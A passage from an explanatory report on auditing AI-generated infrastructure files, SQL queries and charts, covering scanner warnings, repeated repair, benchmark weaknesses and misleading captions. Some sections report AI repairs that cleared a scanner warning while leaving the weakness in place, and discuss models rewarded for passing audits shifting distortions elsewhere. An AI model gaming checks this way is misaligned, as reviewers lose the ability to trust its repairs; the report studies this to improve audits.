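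Human files with a single resource had 4.51 warnings per resource, while those with twenty or more had 1.10, so Shaw compared files of similar size. In that comparison, every model configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many warnings per resource as the human templates. The gap was widest for files with one resource, at 4.9 times, and shrank to 1.4 times for files with twenty or more, where it was no longer statistically significant. Shaw points out that short files are also the ones people are least likely to review carefully.

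Of the 100 tasks, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open remote-login port, so a warning about the resulting file shows that the model followed instructions. When Shaw excluded these tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. Only 15 tasks would reveal a model's own defaults, because they described a function without asking for either a secure or an insecure result. For these, the ratio was 4.0 under Shaw's classification of the tasks and 2.5 under an outside auditor's, so the size of the effect is unclear.

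Shaw's method of counting resources may also have inflated the ratio. The benchmark covers three formats besides Terraform, and the counting program found an average of only 0.9 resources per file in one of them, Amazon's CloudFormation. Undercounting resources inflates the number of warnings per resource and places large files among the small ones. Shaw warns against comparing formats for this reason. However, at least 163 of the 999 generated files in the overall comparison must be in other formats, because only 836 of the 1,196 were Terraform files. This error probably affects the result for single-resource files the most.

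The models' files were still probably less secure than these templates. The multiple of about 3.5 is much less certain, and the templates may be better than typical human work, since they include reference examples that others are meant to copy. Only 27% to 35% of the leading models' files passed validation, so many of the warnings concern services that nobody could have deployed without changes.

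Counting warnings alone can mislead an auditor. Phi3, a small open model, had the fewest warnings in the benchmark because it wrote almost no usable resources, and a file that creates nothing will pass nearly every security rule.

### Repairing the same file repeatedly

A common remedy is to send the scanner's report back to the model and let it try again. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested this with three models on 50 faulty Terraform files. A repair counted as verified if the file could still be parsed, the targeted warning was gone and no new kind of warning had appeared. The models produced verified repairs for 32% to 50% of the files in one attempt, depending on the model and the prompt, and for 68% to 92% with up to two retries. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 17 files on the first attempt, 28 more on the second and only 1 on the third.

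In one of these files, Checkov reported that a server's disks were not encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by turning off the server's public internet address. A person skimming the change could easily approve it because it looks like a security improvement. But the scanner still reported the unencrypted disks, and the model encrypted them on its second attempt.

Single attempts scored low partly because of the test files and how repairs were scored. The files came from Checkov's own test suite, and many deliberately contain several resources that break the same rule. Chauhan counted a repair as failed if any resource in the file still broke the rule, so a model that correctly fixed the resource it was told about could still fail. This may explain why prompts that named the rule and the resource did worse than prompts that named neither.

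Checkov was also both the source of the model's feedback in this experiment and the test of its repairs. A repair that moved a wildcard to a place the rule didn't check could count as verified, and nobody checked how many of the verified repairs served the rule's purpose. The ban on new warnings offers some protection, since nine of Gemini's ten deceptive fixes in *TerraProbe* had triggered one, but so had 16 of its 54 genuine fixes. A reviewer who investigated every repair with a new warning would have looked at 25 and found 9 deceptive ones, a precision of 36%.

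Repeated repair can also break something that was working. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) examined 5,968 runs in which a model wrote a Terraform file and then revised it up to five times in response to error reports. Earlier studies usually reported the best result so far, which can never fall. This study instead tracked 30 Checkov rules across versions to find any that passed in one version and failed in the next.

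Such a regression appeared in 13.8% of runs by one count and 3.3% by another. The counts differ when a rule applies to several resources. Suppose a file has two buckets, one encrypted and one not. The encryption rule passes for one and fails for the other, so the broader count records a regression even if the next version changes neither bucket. The stricter count avoids this by requiring the rule to pass for every bucket before the revision and fail for every bucket afterwards. However, it misses a revision that removes encryption from only one of two encrypted buckets.

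Agyekum and Santos prefer the 3.3% figure and attribute most of the difference to measurement. It is better to treat their figure as a minimum, because a revision that exposes one bucket out of two has caused harm. Comparing each resource with its own earlier version would settle the question, but this is difficult when the model renames or reorganizes resources. Such restructuring accounted for 79% of the regressions in the broader count.

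An auditor should check the final version in full, even if an earlier one passed. Keeping every version also makes sense, because the last may not be the best. In these runs, the average share of rules passed peaked at 83.4% after the fourth revision and fell to 82.6% after the fifth.

### Drift between the file and the service

All of these studies stop before deployment. *TerraProbe*, for example, produced plans with made-up credentials and never contacted a cloud provider. A real service can also change after Terraform creates it. An engineer might open a port by hand during an emergency and forget to close it, or another tool might edit permissions that Terraform set. The difference that builds up between the file and the running service is called *drift*.

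Flow logs show how this affects an audit, because tools check them at both levels. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes a rule that examines Terraform files and plans. AWS's *vpc-flow-logs-enabled* describes one that periodically examines the live account and reports a violation if any virtual network lacks a flow log. If someone deletes a flow log by hand, or creates a network without one through the provider's website, the file check still passes but the live check fails, since neither change appears in the file. The file check would raise a false alarm if a central security team turned on logging for every network with a separate tool.

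The live check can also pass an inadequate log. A flow log can record all traffic, only accepted connections or only rejected ones. Someone investigating a break-in needs the accepted connections, but a log of only rejected ones would satisfy a rule that checks only whether a log exists. AWS's rule has an optional setting for the type of traffic, but an auditor has to know to use it.

Terraform can detect some drift itself, but only in the resources it manages. If nobody has edited the file since the last deployment and `terraform plan`, run with real credentials, still proposes changes, something outside the file has probably changed. An author can use the `ignore_changes` instruction to make Terraform disregard changes to particular settings, for example so that another system can adjust the number of servers, but this also hides drift in those settings. An auditor can search the file for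 `ignore_changes` and check the listed settings in the live account.

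## Testing a query or chart by changing its data

An auditor who can run a specification can also change the data, run it again and check whether the output changes as it should. This can reveal faults that are easy to miss in the specification's text and invisible in the original output.

### One extra row

Suppose the company keeps its survey responses in this table:

| response_id | customer_id | branch | score |
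|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | North | 48 |
| 2 | 102 | North | 56 |
| 3 | 103 | South | 54 |

A manager asks how many North customers answered the survey, and an AI system writes:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM responses WHERE branch = 'North';
```

The query returns 2, which is correct. The auditor then adds a fourth row, in which customer 101 answers the North survey again. The query now returns 3, although there are still only two customers, because it counts responses. The correct version, `COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id)`, returns 2 both times.

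The auditor found this fault without the correct query, knowing only that a second response from the same customer shouldn't change the number of customers. But the test is valid only if the database allows the new row. If it accepts only one response per customer, the original query is fine.

The same fault occurs in BIRD, a widely used collection of questions, databases and human-written queries. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about how many cities are in Orange County, Virginia. BIRD's own query counts rows and gets the right answer because each city in Orange County appears once. For Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but 16 different cities, the same query would return 36. The AI system's query included `DISTINCT` and was right for both counties.

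### Why one database is not enough

Researchers usually score AI-written queries by *execution accuracy*. They run the generated query and a human-written reference query on the same test database, and count the generated query as correct if the results match. A query that wrongly omits `DISTINCT` therefore passes if the database contains no duplicates. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query that omits a condition on salary, which passes if everyone it selects happens to meet the condition. When the test data is sparse, many wrong queries match the reference because both return nothing. A good query can also fail because its columns are named or ordered differently.

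A test can also miss errors because of how it compares results. BIRD compares them as sets, which ignores repeated rows. If a query should list each customer once but lists some twice, it passes no matter how many duplicates a tester adds to the data. The count in the example above would still fail, because 3 and 2 differ. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that lets users choose whether repeated rows count.

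The fact that a query runs and returns rows is even weaker evidence that it is correct. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tested how well various signals separate correct from incorrect queries on 800 BIRD questions. Each signal's score was the probability that it ranks a random correct query above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. Whether the query ran and returned rows scored exactly 0.500, while language models that read the query scored between 0.72 and 0.78. Richardson labeled the queries by execution accuracy, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

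### Searching for data that separates two queries

A single database on which two queries give different results proves that they aren't equivalent. No program can decide for every pair of queries whether they always give the same results, but a program can check every possible database up to a fixed size, such as five rows per table. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) used this method to re-examine AI-written queries that had passed BIRD's official test.

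The SpotIt tool treats every value in the tables as an unknown, so it doesn't have to try databases one at a time. It writes logical conditions that describe both queries, the database's rules and the requirement that the results differ. A solver then looks for values that meet all the conditions. Suppose a table has one row with an unknown score *x*. One query selects the row if *x* > 50, and the other selects it if *x* ≥ 50. The results differ only when *x* = 50, so the solver returns a table containing that score.

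If the solver proves that no such values exist, SpotIt tries two rows per table, then three, up to five. Exposing the missing `DISTINCT` requires two rows, because a single row can't repeat a customer. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the limit, they found many more differences with two rows than with one, and few new ones beyond three.

SpotIt's translation of SQL is not exact, for example when rows tie in a sorted list. So SpotIt uses a real database system to run both queries on each database it finds and check whether the results differ. They did in 93% to 96% of cases.

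SpotIt's stricter test lowered the accuracy of ten AI systems on 1,533 BIRD questions by 10 to 14 percentage points. The top-ranked system fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, and to fourth place, because 207 of its queries had passed the official test but gave different results from the reference query on some other database. SpotIt took less than four seconds on average to find a difference.

A query can also pass because SpotIt can't analyse it. SpotIt could translate about 95% of the query pairs for the top-ranked system. On Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, it could translate only 51% of the pairs for GPT-5, mostly because the rest used features it doesn't support, such as ranking functions. An auditor should therefore distinguish between "equivalent up to five rows" and "not checked".

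### When the reference query is wrong

The drop in accuracy does not mean that the AI systems made that many more mistakes. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen differences for the top-ranked system. The AI's query was wrong in 26% of them and the question was ambiguous in 10%, but in more than half the human-written reference was wrong. If the 26% held for all 207 queries, about 54 of the AI's queries would be wrong, which accounts for 3.5 of the 13.5 points.

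On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference on other data. The reference was faulty in 31 of these cases, and the question was ambiguous in 3. The AI systems were wrong in the other 2.

One of the faulty references looks for patients with an abnormal protein level, where the codes `-` and `+-` both mean normal. Its condition, `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, excludes only `-`, though it appears to exclude both codes. The database evaluates `'+-'` on its own and treats it as false. On the official database, the reference and an AI-written query returned the same date of birth. SpotIt found a database with one patient, whose result is `+-`. Only the reference returned that patient. The fault is much easier to see there than in a full medical database.

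Some of the differences depend on data that may never occur. For example, two queries calculate a football team's average speed of play, one with SQL's built-in average, which skips missing values, and the other by dividing the total by the number of rows. Their results differ only if a speed is missing, and none is missing in BIRD's data. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the search to plausible data. It finds patterns in the test database, such as a column with no missing values, and uses a language model to select those likely to hold elsewhere. The model kept 1,916 of 6,264 patterns. With these restrictions, the top-ranked system scored 63.4%, compared with 60.1% without them in the same study.

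Restrictions can also hide real faults. One BIRD question asks about districts where the average income is above 8,000 and at most 9,000. The reference query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which wrongly includes 8,000. The lowest income in the test database is 8,110, so restricting incomes to the observed range would exclude 8,000, the only value that exposes the fault. In this case the language model relaxed the restriction. An auditor has to make the same judgement about the missing speeds, which matter only if some future records will lack a speed.

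### Testing without a reference query

An auditor checking a chatbot's query rarely has a query known to be correct to compare it with. The auditor can instead ask a second AI system to write its own query and look for data on which the two return different results. *SQLoom* (2026) describes a simple way to build such data by copying a small part of the database, duplicating some rows with new identifiers, moving values to the boundaries of the queries' conditions, and adding related rows. The changed copy is useful if it still obeys the database's rules and the queries return different results. A difference shows that at least one query is wrong or that the question is ambiguous. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both systems may have made the same mistake.

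An auditor can also have a language model invent a small database and independently work out the right answer to the user's question, then run the query on that database and compare the answers. In tests by Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, this method wrongly accepted 59.5% of incorrect queries and wrongly rejected 16.9% of correct ones. A model that only read the query accepted 77.5% of the incorrect ones and rejected 6.2% of the correct ones. Running the query on invented data caught more faults but also raised more false alarms. If 20 of 100 queries were wrong, this method would flag about 8 of them along with about 14 correct ones, a precision of about 37%.

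Those rates depend on reference queries, so they have the same weakness as execution accuracy. The researchers examined 90 reference queries that the method had rejected and found that 63 were faulty or paired with an ambiguous question, so some of the apparent false alarms were justified.

### Queries that call a language model

Some databases now let a query pass each row to a language model. In Google's BigQuery, for example, a query can use `AI.IF` to ask a model whether a review is positive. Two reasonable wordings of that question can produce different answers on borderline reviews. In an example from *The Stochastic Shift* (Alrashed, Özcan and colleagues, 2026), the reference query counts 9 positive reviews, and a query with a slightly different prompt counts 11, including the same 9. The researchers consider both queries valid, but the second fails under execution accuracy.

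They had a model write queries for BigQuery and for ThalamusDB, an academic system, and checked by hand which ones were valid. They then compared several automatic judges, each of which also had a reference query. The table shows the BigQuery results, with counts worked out from the published percentages. Those percentages imply only 36 queries, 25 valid and 11 flawed.

| Judge | Valid queries accepted | Flawed queries rejected | Correct verdicts |
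|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 9 of 25 | 10 of 11 | 52.8% |
| Model that compares the queries' logic | 19 of 25 | 10 of 11 | 80.6% |
| The same, also shown the execution results | 21 of 25 | 9 of 11 | 83.3% |
| Model that imagines data to separate the queries | 17 of 25 | 11 of 11 | 77.8% |
| The same, also shown the execution results | 14 of 25 | 10 of 11 | 66.7% |
| Separate assessment of ordinary SQL and AI prompts | 25 of 25 | 10 of 11 | 97.2% |

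A judge that accepted every query would have been right 69.4% of the time, compared with 52.8% for execution accuracy. Execution accuracy made 17 mistakes, 16 of which were rejections of valid queries. Its low score therefore mainly reflects variation in the answers of AI conditions and is little evidence of how often it accepts faulty queries.

It did accept some faulty queries. One lacked a necessary `DISTINCT`, but the fault didn't show because the test database contained no duplicates. The model that made up its own data caught this fault by including duplicate values, but it also rejected 8 of the 25 valid queries.

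Seeing the execution results lowered that model's accuracy from 77.8% to 66.7%, a difference of four queries. The researchers think the real results conflicted with the instruction to imagine other data. The model that compared the queries' logic judged one more query correctly when it saw the results. Neither change is large enough to show whether execution results generally help. But they can mislead a model. One model accepted a query that removed duplicates it should have kept, because the correct query returned the same rows on that database.

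The best judge in the table assesses the ordinary SQL separately from the AI prompts. It was right about 35 of the 36 BigQuery queries and, by the same arithmetic, 14 of 15 on ThalamusDB. These samples are small, and the researchers designed the method themselves, so its lead needs confirmation on other queries. Separating the two parts would also help an auditor who wants to test a query by changing its data. Replacing each AI condition with `TRUE` leaves an ordinary query that gives repeatable results, which the auditor can check by adding duplicate rows to the data.

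### Changing the data behind a chart

A chart, too, has no reference answer to compare it with. Software testers use *metamorphic testing* in such cases. They change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then check for that effect. Adding the extra survey response was a test of this kind.

McNutt and colleagues applied the method to what they call *visualization mirages*. A mirage is a chart that seems to support a message at first glance, but whose support disappears or becomes doubtful when someone looks more closely at the chart, the data or the analysis. They propose four tests:

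| Test | Change to the data | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Put the rows in a different order | The picture changes |
| Bootstrap | Resample the rows behind each bar | The bars often change order |
| Contract records | Randomly cut every bar to the number of rows behind the smallest one | The bars often change order |
| Randomize | Reassign the values to categories at random | The bars often stay much the same |

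Shuffling the rows behind a scatterplot can expose hidden points. Where points of different colours overlap, the ones drawn last cover the others, so a new row order changes the picture. The test compares the two pictures pixel by pixel and ignores differences below a threshold that the user sets. It misses hidden points of the same colour, because the picture looks the same whichever is on top. Making the points slightly transparent exposes those, but this changes the specification rather than the data.

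### The bootstrap test step by step

The *bootstrap* is a standard statistical method for estimating how much a result might vary if someone had collected a different sample. For a bar chart of averages, the test works like this:

1. Record the order of the bars from shortest to tallest.
2. Find the data rows behind each bar.
3. For each bar, draw the same number of rows at random from its own rows. The same row can be drawn more than once.
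4. Recalculate the averages and check whether the bars are still in the original order.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 *N* times. The chart passes if the order stays the same in at least a chosen share of the repetitions.

If each branch's average comes from 25 responses with a standard deviation of 10 points, South, with an average of 54, would score higher than North, with 52, in about 76 of 100 repetitions. With 400 responses per branch, South would score higher in nearly all of them. The chart looks the same in both cases, but only the larger sample gives good evidence that South's customers are happier.

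McNutt and colleagues used 100 repetitions and let the user set the required share, because the right value depends on the chart and its purpose. If the auditor requires 95%, the first chart fails and the second passes. A chart close to the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next, since a share of 95% measured over 100 repetitions has a standard error of about two percentage points. More repetitions would make this less likely, and a fixed random seed would prevent it.

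The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but a normal approximation gives rough estimates for the 95% threshold. If the two branches' customers were equally satisfied overall, about one sample in ten would still produce a chart that passes. If South's customers were 2 points happier overall and each branch had 100 responses, the test would flag about 59% of charts. Those flags are false alarms if the chart only reports what the respondents said, but they are reasonable if it is meant to describe all customers, because the sample is too small to establish the difference.

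Charts with many bars cause more false alarms. If a chart ranks ten branches and several in the middle have similar scores, two of those will often swap places. The test counts that as a failure even if the chart's message is only that one branch is far ahead. An auditor can avoid this by checking only whether the leading branch stays first.

McNutt and colleagues tried their tests on 600 simulated datasets, each with two groups. They varied the difference between the groups' averages, the size of one group, its spread and the number of outliers. They left out the shuffle test because row order had no effect on these charts. In the bootstrap test, the difference between the bars generally became less stable as the data became less reliable, which shows that the tests respond to the right problems. But the researchers measured how much the bars varied without setting a threshold for a warning,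 so the results don't show how many bad charts the tests would catch.

The tests are also slower than a linter. Checking one chart can take more than a minute, according to Tableau Research's page for the prototype. The prototype supports only a small subset of Vega-Lite.

### What these tests need and what they miss

An auditor needs the data, a way to run the specification on a changed copy, and an expectation about what should happen. The data also has to be detailed enough, which for a bootstrap test of averages means having the individual responses. The short Vega-Lite specification from the first section contains only the two averages, 52 and 54, so there is one row behind each bar. Resampling one row always gives the same row, so the chart would pass the test however unreliable the averages were.

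The expectation usually comes from knowing what the data means. In the earlier example of a filter that drops records marked "a", the auditor could change one "A" to "a" and rerun the query. Someone who knows that the two spellings mean the same thing would expect the total to stay the same.

These tests can easily miss a truncated axis. With 400 responses per branch, the misleading satisfaction chart would pass the bootstrap test, because South stays ahead wherever the axis starts. An auditor could test for this fault by halving every score. In an accurate bar chart, the ratio between the bars would stay the same, but with the axis fixed at 50 to 55, both bars would disappear. Reading the `domain` line is much simpler, though. McNutt and colleagues make the same point about inverted axes, and recommend using these tests alongside direct checks of the specification.

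Resampling also can't restore records that are missing from the data. In the earlier chart of energy use by country, cutting every year to the same number of records would probably expose the false plunge in the 2012 total, because the total depends on how many countries the data includes. It wouldn't expose the false jump in the average, because the remaining 2012 records would still come mainly from rich countries. Resampling can also miss data that someone falsified before the auditor received it.

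Like rule checkers, these tests can pass a chart that answers the wrong question. A chart that shows sales instead of satisfaction can still change correctly every time the data changes.

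## How a specification that passes its checks can still mislead

A chart can pass all of the checks described so far and still leave readers with a false belief, because the specification doesn't contain everything that shapes what they believe.

### The same trend made twice

Suppose South's manager asks an AI system for a chart of how customer satisfaction at the branch has improved. The company's file has South's average score for each of the first eight months of the year:

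| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 63 | 60 | 55 | 48 | 49 | 51 | 52 | 54 |

The score fell by 9 points over the eight months but rose by 6 points between April and August. The AI system writes:

```json
{
  "data": {"url": "south.csv"},
  "transform": [{"filter": "datum.month >= 4"}],
  "mark": "line",
  "encoding": {
    "x": {"field": "month", "type": "ordinal"},
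    "y": {
      "field": "score",
      "type": "quantitative",
      "scale": {"zero": false}
    }
  }
}
```

The `transform` line drops the first three months, so the chart shows a steady rise from 48 to 54. A linter would probably pass it, since a line chart's axis doesn't have to include zero.

Now suppose someone deletes the first three rows of `south.csv` before the AI system opens it. The system writes the same specification without the `transform` line, and the renderer draws the same picture.

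An auditor who reads the first specification can see the filter that removes the earlier scores, delete it and run the rest, which makes the fall from 63 visible again. The filter may be justified, for example if the company changed its questionnaire in April and the earlier scores aren't comparable, but the auditor now knows to ask about it.

The second specification has no such line. Re-rendering it reproduces the chart, and the missing months are a consistent error because the chart, the specification and the file all agree. In both versions, the only clue in the chart is that its axis starts at month 4. That clue would be gone if someone had instead deleted the lowest individual responses before calculating the monthly averages.

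To find the deletion, the auditor needs a source that the chart's maker didn't prepare, such as the survey system's own count of responses per month or an old backup. Gaps in the responses' ID numbers are also worth investigating, although databases sometimes skip numbers even when nothing has been deleted.

### What happens before the specification reads the data

Averages and totals can hide as much as deletions can. If a file has one figure per quarter, the auditor can't tell from the specification how many records went into each figure. McNutt and colleagues give an invented example in which aggregated sales appear to fall in the last quarter of 2010 because three months of data are missing. Asking for the number of records for each month would expose the gap.

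Sometimes nobody collected the relevant records. Crime maps usually draw on emergency calls and police reports, which leave out much financial crime. McNutt and colleagues show that a map of white-collar crime highlights different parts of a city. Comparing files would not reveal the missing cases, because nobody removed anything. The auditor has to find out how the data was collected and which cases could never have entered it.

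A specification can also load its data from a web address, in which case the auditor can see the address but not what it returned when the chart was made. If the page fetches new data every time it loads, the published chart can change after the audit without any edit to the specification. A saved copy of the data, with a hash recorded when the chart was made, lets the auditor confirm what the original chart showed. For a chart that keeps updating, approval covers only the data the auditor saw, and someone has to repeat the data checks when the data changes.

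### Defaults, functions and names

Vega-Lite first translates a specification into a longer one in a lower-level language, Vega. An auditor can also read the Vega version, where many of the default settings are written out. But a web page can pass the renderer a separate configuration file with its own defaults, so the auditor should ask for that file or measure the chart as it appears on the page.

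A Python script may do much of its processing inside a custom function. A line such as `draw_trend(scores)` shows which data goes in, but the function might smooth the numbers or drop outliers before plotting. The auditor can read the function's code, but it is often quicker to pass the function a few simple values, such as 10, 20 and 40, and check where the points land.

Names and comments can also be wrong. A line labeled as removing duplicate responses may remove other responses too, perhaps because someone edited the line and forgot to update the comment. An auditor can check what the line does by counting the rows before and after it runs and looking at the ones it removed. The auditor can also give a second reviewer a copy with neutral names and no comments. If the two reviewers disagree, the wording may have influenced the first one. Unusual characters can make text display differently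 from how software reads it, so a program should check the file for them.

### Captions and missing comparisons

Suppose the manager publishes the chart under the title "New training is winning back South's customers". The title may be in the specification, but a linter can check only that it exists. Captions are often elsewhere, such as in a chatbot's reply or a web page's text, so an auditor who receives only the specification never sees them. The wording matters because readers may remember it better than the data. McNutt and colleagues cite experiments by Kong and colleagues in which slanted titles affected what people later recalled.

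The remedy is to split the caption into separate claims and check what data each one needs. The five months in the chart support the claim that "satisfaction rose between April and August". A claim that customers are coming back needs the earlier months and some data on customers. A claim that training caused the rise needs at least a comparison with a branch that had no training.

That comparison is easy to leave out. If North had no training and its score rose by 10 points over the same months, South's 6-point rise would look much less impressive. The auditor couldn't learn this from a specification that plots only South, but could by running it again with every branch included, if the data covers them.

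A caption can also mislead a model reviewer. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) describes a way to measure this. A language model rewrites a figure's caption so that about 70% stays correct but two or three claims are false, with numbers 20% to 40% away from the true ones. The model under test then describes the figure with this caption beside it. The score counts only the false claims that the description addresses, and is the share of those on which the model follows the figure rather than the caption. A model could therefore score well by writing very little. Auditors can easily reduce the risk of being misled by having the reviewer describe the chart before it sees the caption.

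### How people misled with COVID-19 charts

The best evidence on how often each kind of fault occurs comes from COVID-19 charts posted on Twitter. Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, analysed 9,958 English-language posts containing such charts, from May 2020 to September 2021. They sampled posts on the topic in general, rather than charts already called misleading.

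Only 12% of the posts had a chart that broke a common design guideline, for example with a truncated axis or two y-axes. Most posts just reported data, but 1,539 used a chart to argue for something, and 84% of those contained a reasoning error. The share was 62% among posts that supported measures such as masks and vaccination, 95% among posts that opposed them, and 97% among the few that promoted alternative treatments. Only ten posts misread the chart itself, and the most common errors were inferring a cause from a chart (691 posts), cherry-picking (575) and judging the pandemic against an arbitrary threshold (453).

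Design faults were no more common in the posts with reasoning errors (11%) than in the others (13%). A perfect checker of design rules would therefore have passed the charts in about nine out of ten of the misleading posts. Even in the rest, Lisnic and colleagues found that the design fault usually exaggerated an argument that would have survived without it. This is a limit on what specification checks can achieve when they cover only explicit design rules, as in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?*

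Several of the posts resemble the South chart. One compared US cases in July and August of 2020 and 2021 to argue that vaccination had failed, but left out the sharp fall in cases in early 2021. Another pointed out that highly vaccinated Iceland had 119 times as many cases as Nigeria, but Iceland was also doing more than 200 times as many tests per person.

One post used a chart from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that most people infected in a Massachusetts outbreak were vaccinated. The post called vaccinated people "super-spreaders", but the chart didn't show how many people in the area were vaccinated. Suppose 800 people in a town of 1,000 are vaccinated, and 5% of them catch the virus, compared with 15% of the other 200. That gives 40 cases among vaccinated people and 30 among unvaccinated people, so most of those infected are vaccinated even though vaccination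 cuts the risk by two thirds. Lisnic and colleagues recommend putting the vaccination rate in the chart, because people who copy a chart often leave out its footnotes.

More than half of the posts that argued for something used screenshots of charts from reputable sources, and many of those charts came from interactive dashboards where users choose the countries and dates. Those choices are much like the filter in South's first specification. An auditor with the dashboard's settings could see and undo them, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the settings.

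The study probably understates the harm that design faults do. Lisnic and colleagues judged whether a post was misleading by what its author wrote, so a truncated axis that misled thousands of readers who posted nothing wouldn't count. They chose this method because direct judgements were unreliable. When four people rated how deceptive 400 posts were, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. One researcher then labelled the whole collection, so the 84% figure depends heavily on one person's reading of the arguments.

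The mix of faults also depends on which charts researchers study. Lisnic and colleagues found design problems in 57% of the charts in Lo and colleagues' earlier collection, all of which people had labelled misleading. Only 7% were drawn faithfully but carried a misleading message. People may notice bad axes more easily than bad arguments. AI-made charts could have yet another mix of faults.

### How well models catch each kind

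In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) gave 16 language models 2,336 of these posts, half of which were originally labeled misleading. Each model saw the chart and its caption and had to decide whether the chart was misleading, without a list of errors to look for.

The models did barely better than chance, scoring between 0.04 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma 3 flagged nearly every post. GPT-5.4, the best model, caught 86% of the misleading posts but also flagged 67% of the others. About 24% of the posts in the original collection had some misleading element, and at that rate only about 29% of GPT-5.4's flags would be correct.

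The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models that the chart "may contain distortions, manipulations, or design choices that misrepresent the data". The labels are also debatable, because a post counts as misleading if it has either a reasoning error or a design fault. By subtraction, nearly half of the misleading posts in the original collection had only a design fault, and some of those described their charts accurately.

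Blasilli and Angelini also tested the models on 130 charts from VisLies, a gallery of charts that deceive mostly through design distortions. GPT-5.4 flagged 92% to 94% of them. The researchers treat this as real skill, but the gallery has no sound charts, and a model that flags two thirds of sound posts would flag many of these charts even without recognizing their faults. The result is therefore weak evidence that models find design faults more easily.

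The study did not report detection rates for each kind of error, but Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, did. They sorted 3,015 charts with captions into four groups, according to whether the chart, the caption, both or neither was misleading. They gave each model definitions of the errors and asked which ones were present. When only the chart was misleading, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.50 when only the caption was. GPT-5 showed a similar gap. These are F1 scores for some of the individual errors across the whole collection:

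| Error | Where it is | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two y-axes | Chart | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Cause inferred from a chart | Caption | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Truncated axis | Chart | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Arbitrary threshold | Caption | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Inverted axis | Chart | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Cherry-picking | Caption | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Unfounded doubts about the data | Caption | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Missing baseline or other statistical context | Caption | 0.11 | 0.13 |

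The division between charts and captions explains only part of this. Both models were better at spotting unjustified causal claims than truncated axes, probably because captions that make such claims usually contain telltale words. They did badly when something was missing, such as a baseline. Some scores were also low partly because the errors were rare, which lowers precision.

The models flagged many sound charts here too. Gemini 3 Pro correctly reported no errors for 47% of the sound pairs, and GPT-5 for 30%. Lalai and colleagues advise against using such models without human review. Newer models may do better.

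Telling a model exactly what to look for can help a lot. In *Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?*, Alexander, Nanda and colleagues (2024) asked older models about one named error at a time in posts from the same Twitter collection. They measured the chance that a model rates a faulty post above a sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. For arbitrary thresholds, GPT-4o scored 0.35 when given only the error's name and 0.81 when also given a definition and three examples. For cherry-picking, adding the definition and examples made almost no difference.

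One post showed that cases in England had fallen below 500 a day and declared that the virus was "just gone". GPT-4V reported 0% certainty that the post set an arbitrary threshold when it was given only the name of that error, but 100% when it was given the definition. An auditor should therefore ask a model about each kind of error separately and define it.

None of these three studies gave the models a specification or the source data, so they don't show how much either would help. A filter written out in the specification would probably make cherry-picking easier to spot, but it wouldn't help when nobody collected a baseline.

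### Whether audits push deception elsewhere

If auditors read specifications, anyone who wants to mislead has a reason to do it through the data or the framing instead. A manager who expects questions about a filter might remove the rows from the data file beforehand, or keep the full data and write a misleading caption. If so, auditing specifications moves deception to places where it is harder to find. It could even make the deception more effective, if readers trust a misleading chart more because its specification passed an audit.

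The audit still narrows the search, because an auditor who has ruled out a hidden filter or a distorted axis in the specification can concentrate on where the data came from and what the caption claims. Removing rows from the data file instead of filtering them in the specification also leaves a different kind of record. A manager can defend a filter as a choice about what to show, but it is much harder to explain why a file lacks three months of scores that the survey system still has. This works only if the original data survives somewhere that the chart's maker can't edit.

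There is little evidence for either side. The Twitter study fits the first argument, since most misleading posts had well-designed charts, but nobody was auditing specifications there. People may have used well-designed charts because official ones were easy to copy. Lisnic and colleagues speculate that design tricks are risky for a deceiver because other users can read the true values from the axis and expose the deception. That would be displacement caused by readers instead of auditors.

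*TerraProbe* offers weak evidence that a check can displace a fault even when nobody intends to deceive. Some of the repairs cleared a scanner's warning but left the weakness in place, though these cases were few and their labels doubtful. The reply rests mostly on reasoning like the South example, not on any measurement of how often auditors then find the altered file.

Displacement also requires a person who reacts to the audit, or a model whose instructions or training reward it for passing. An AI system that drops three months of data by mistake will keep doing so in the specification, where an auditor can see it. Specification audits should therefore work well against accidental errors. They are weakest when the same person controls the data, the specification and the caption, and knows what the auditor will read.

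Researchers could test this argument by asking people and AI systems to make a disappointing dataset look good, telling half of them that an auditor will read the specification, and recording where each group puts the distortions. If the warned group puts them in different places, auditors could then examine the results, with and without the original data, to see whether those distortions are harder to find.

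## Research reports written by AI, with and without their code and logs

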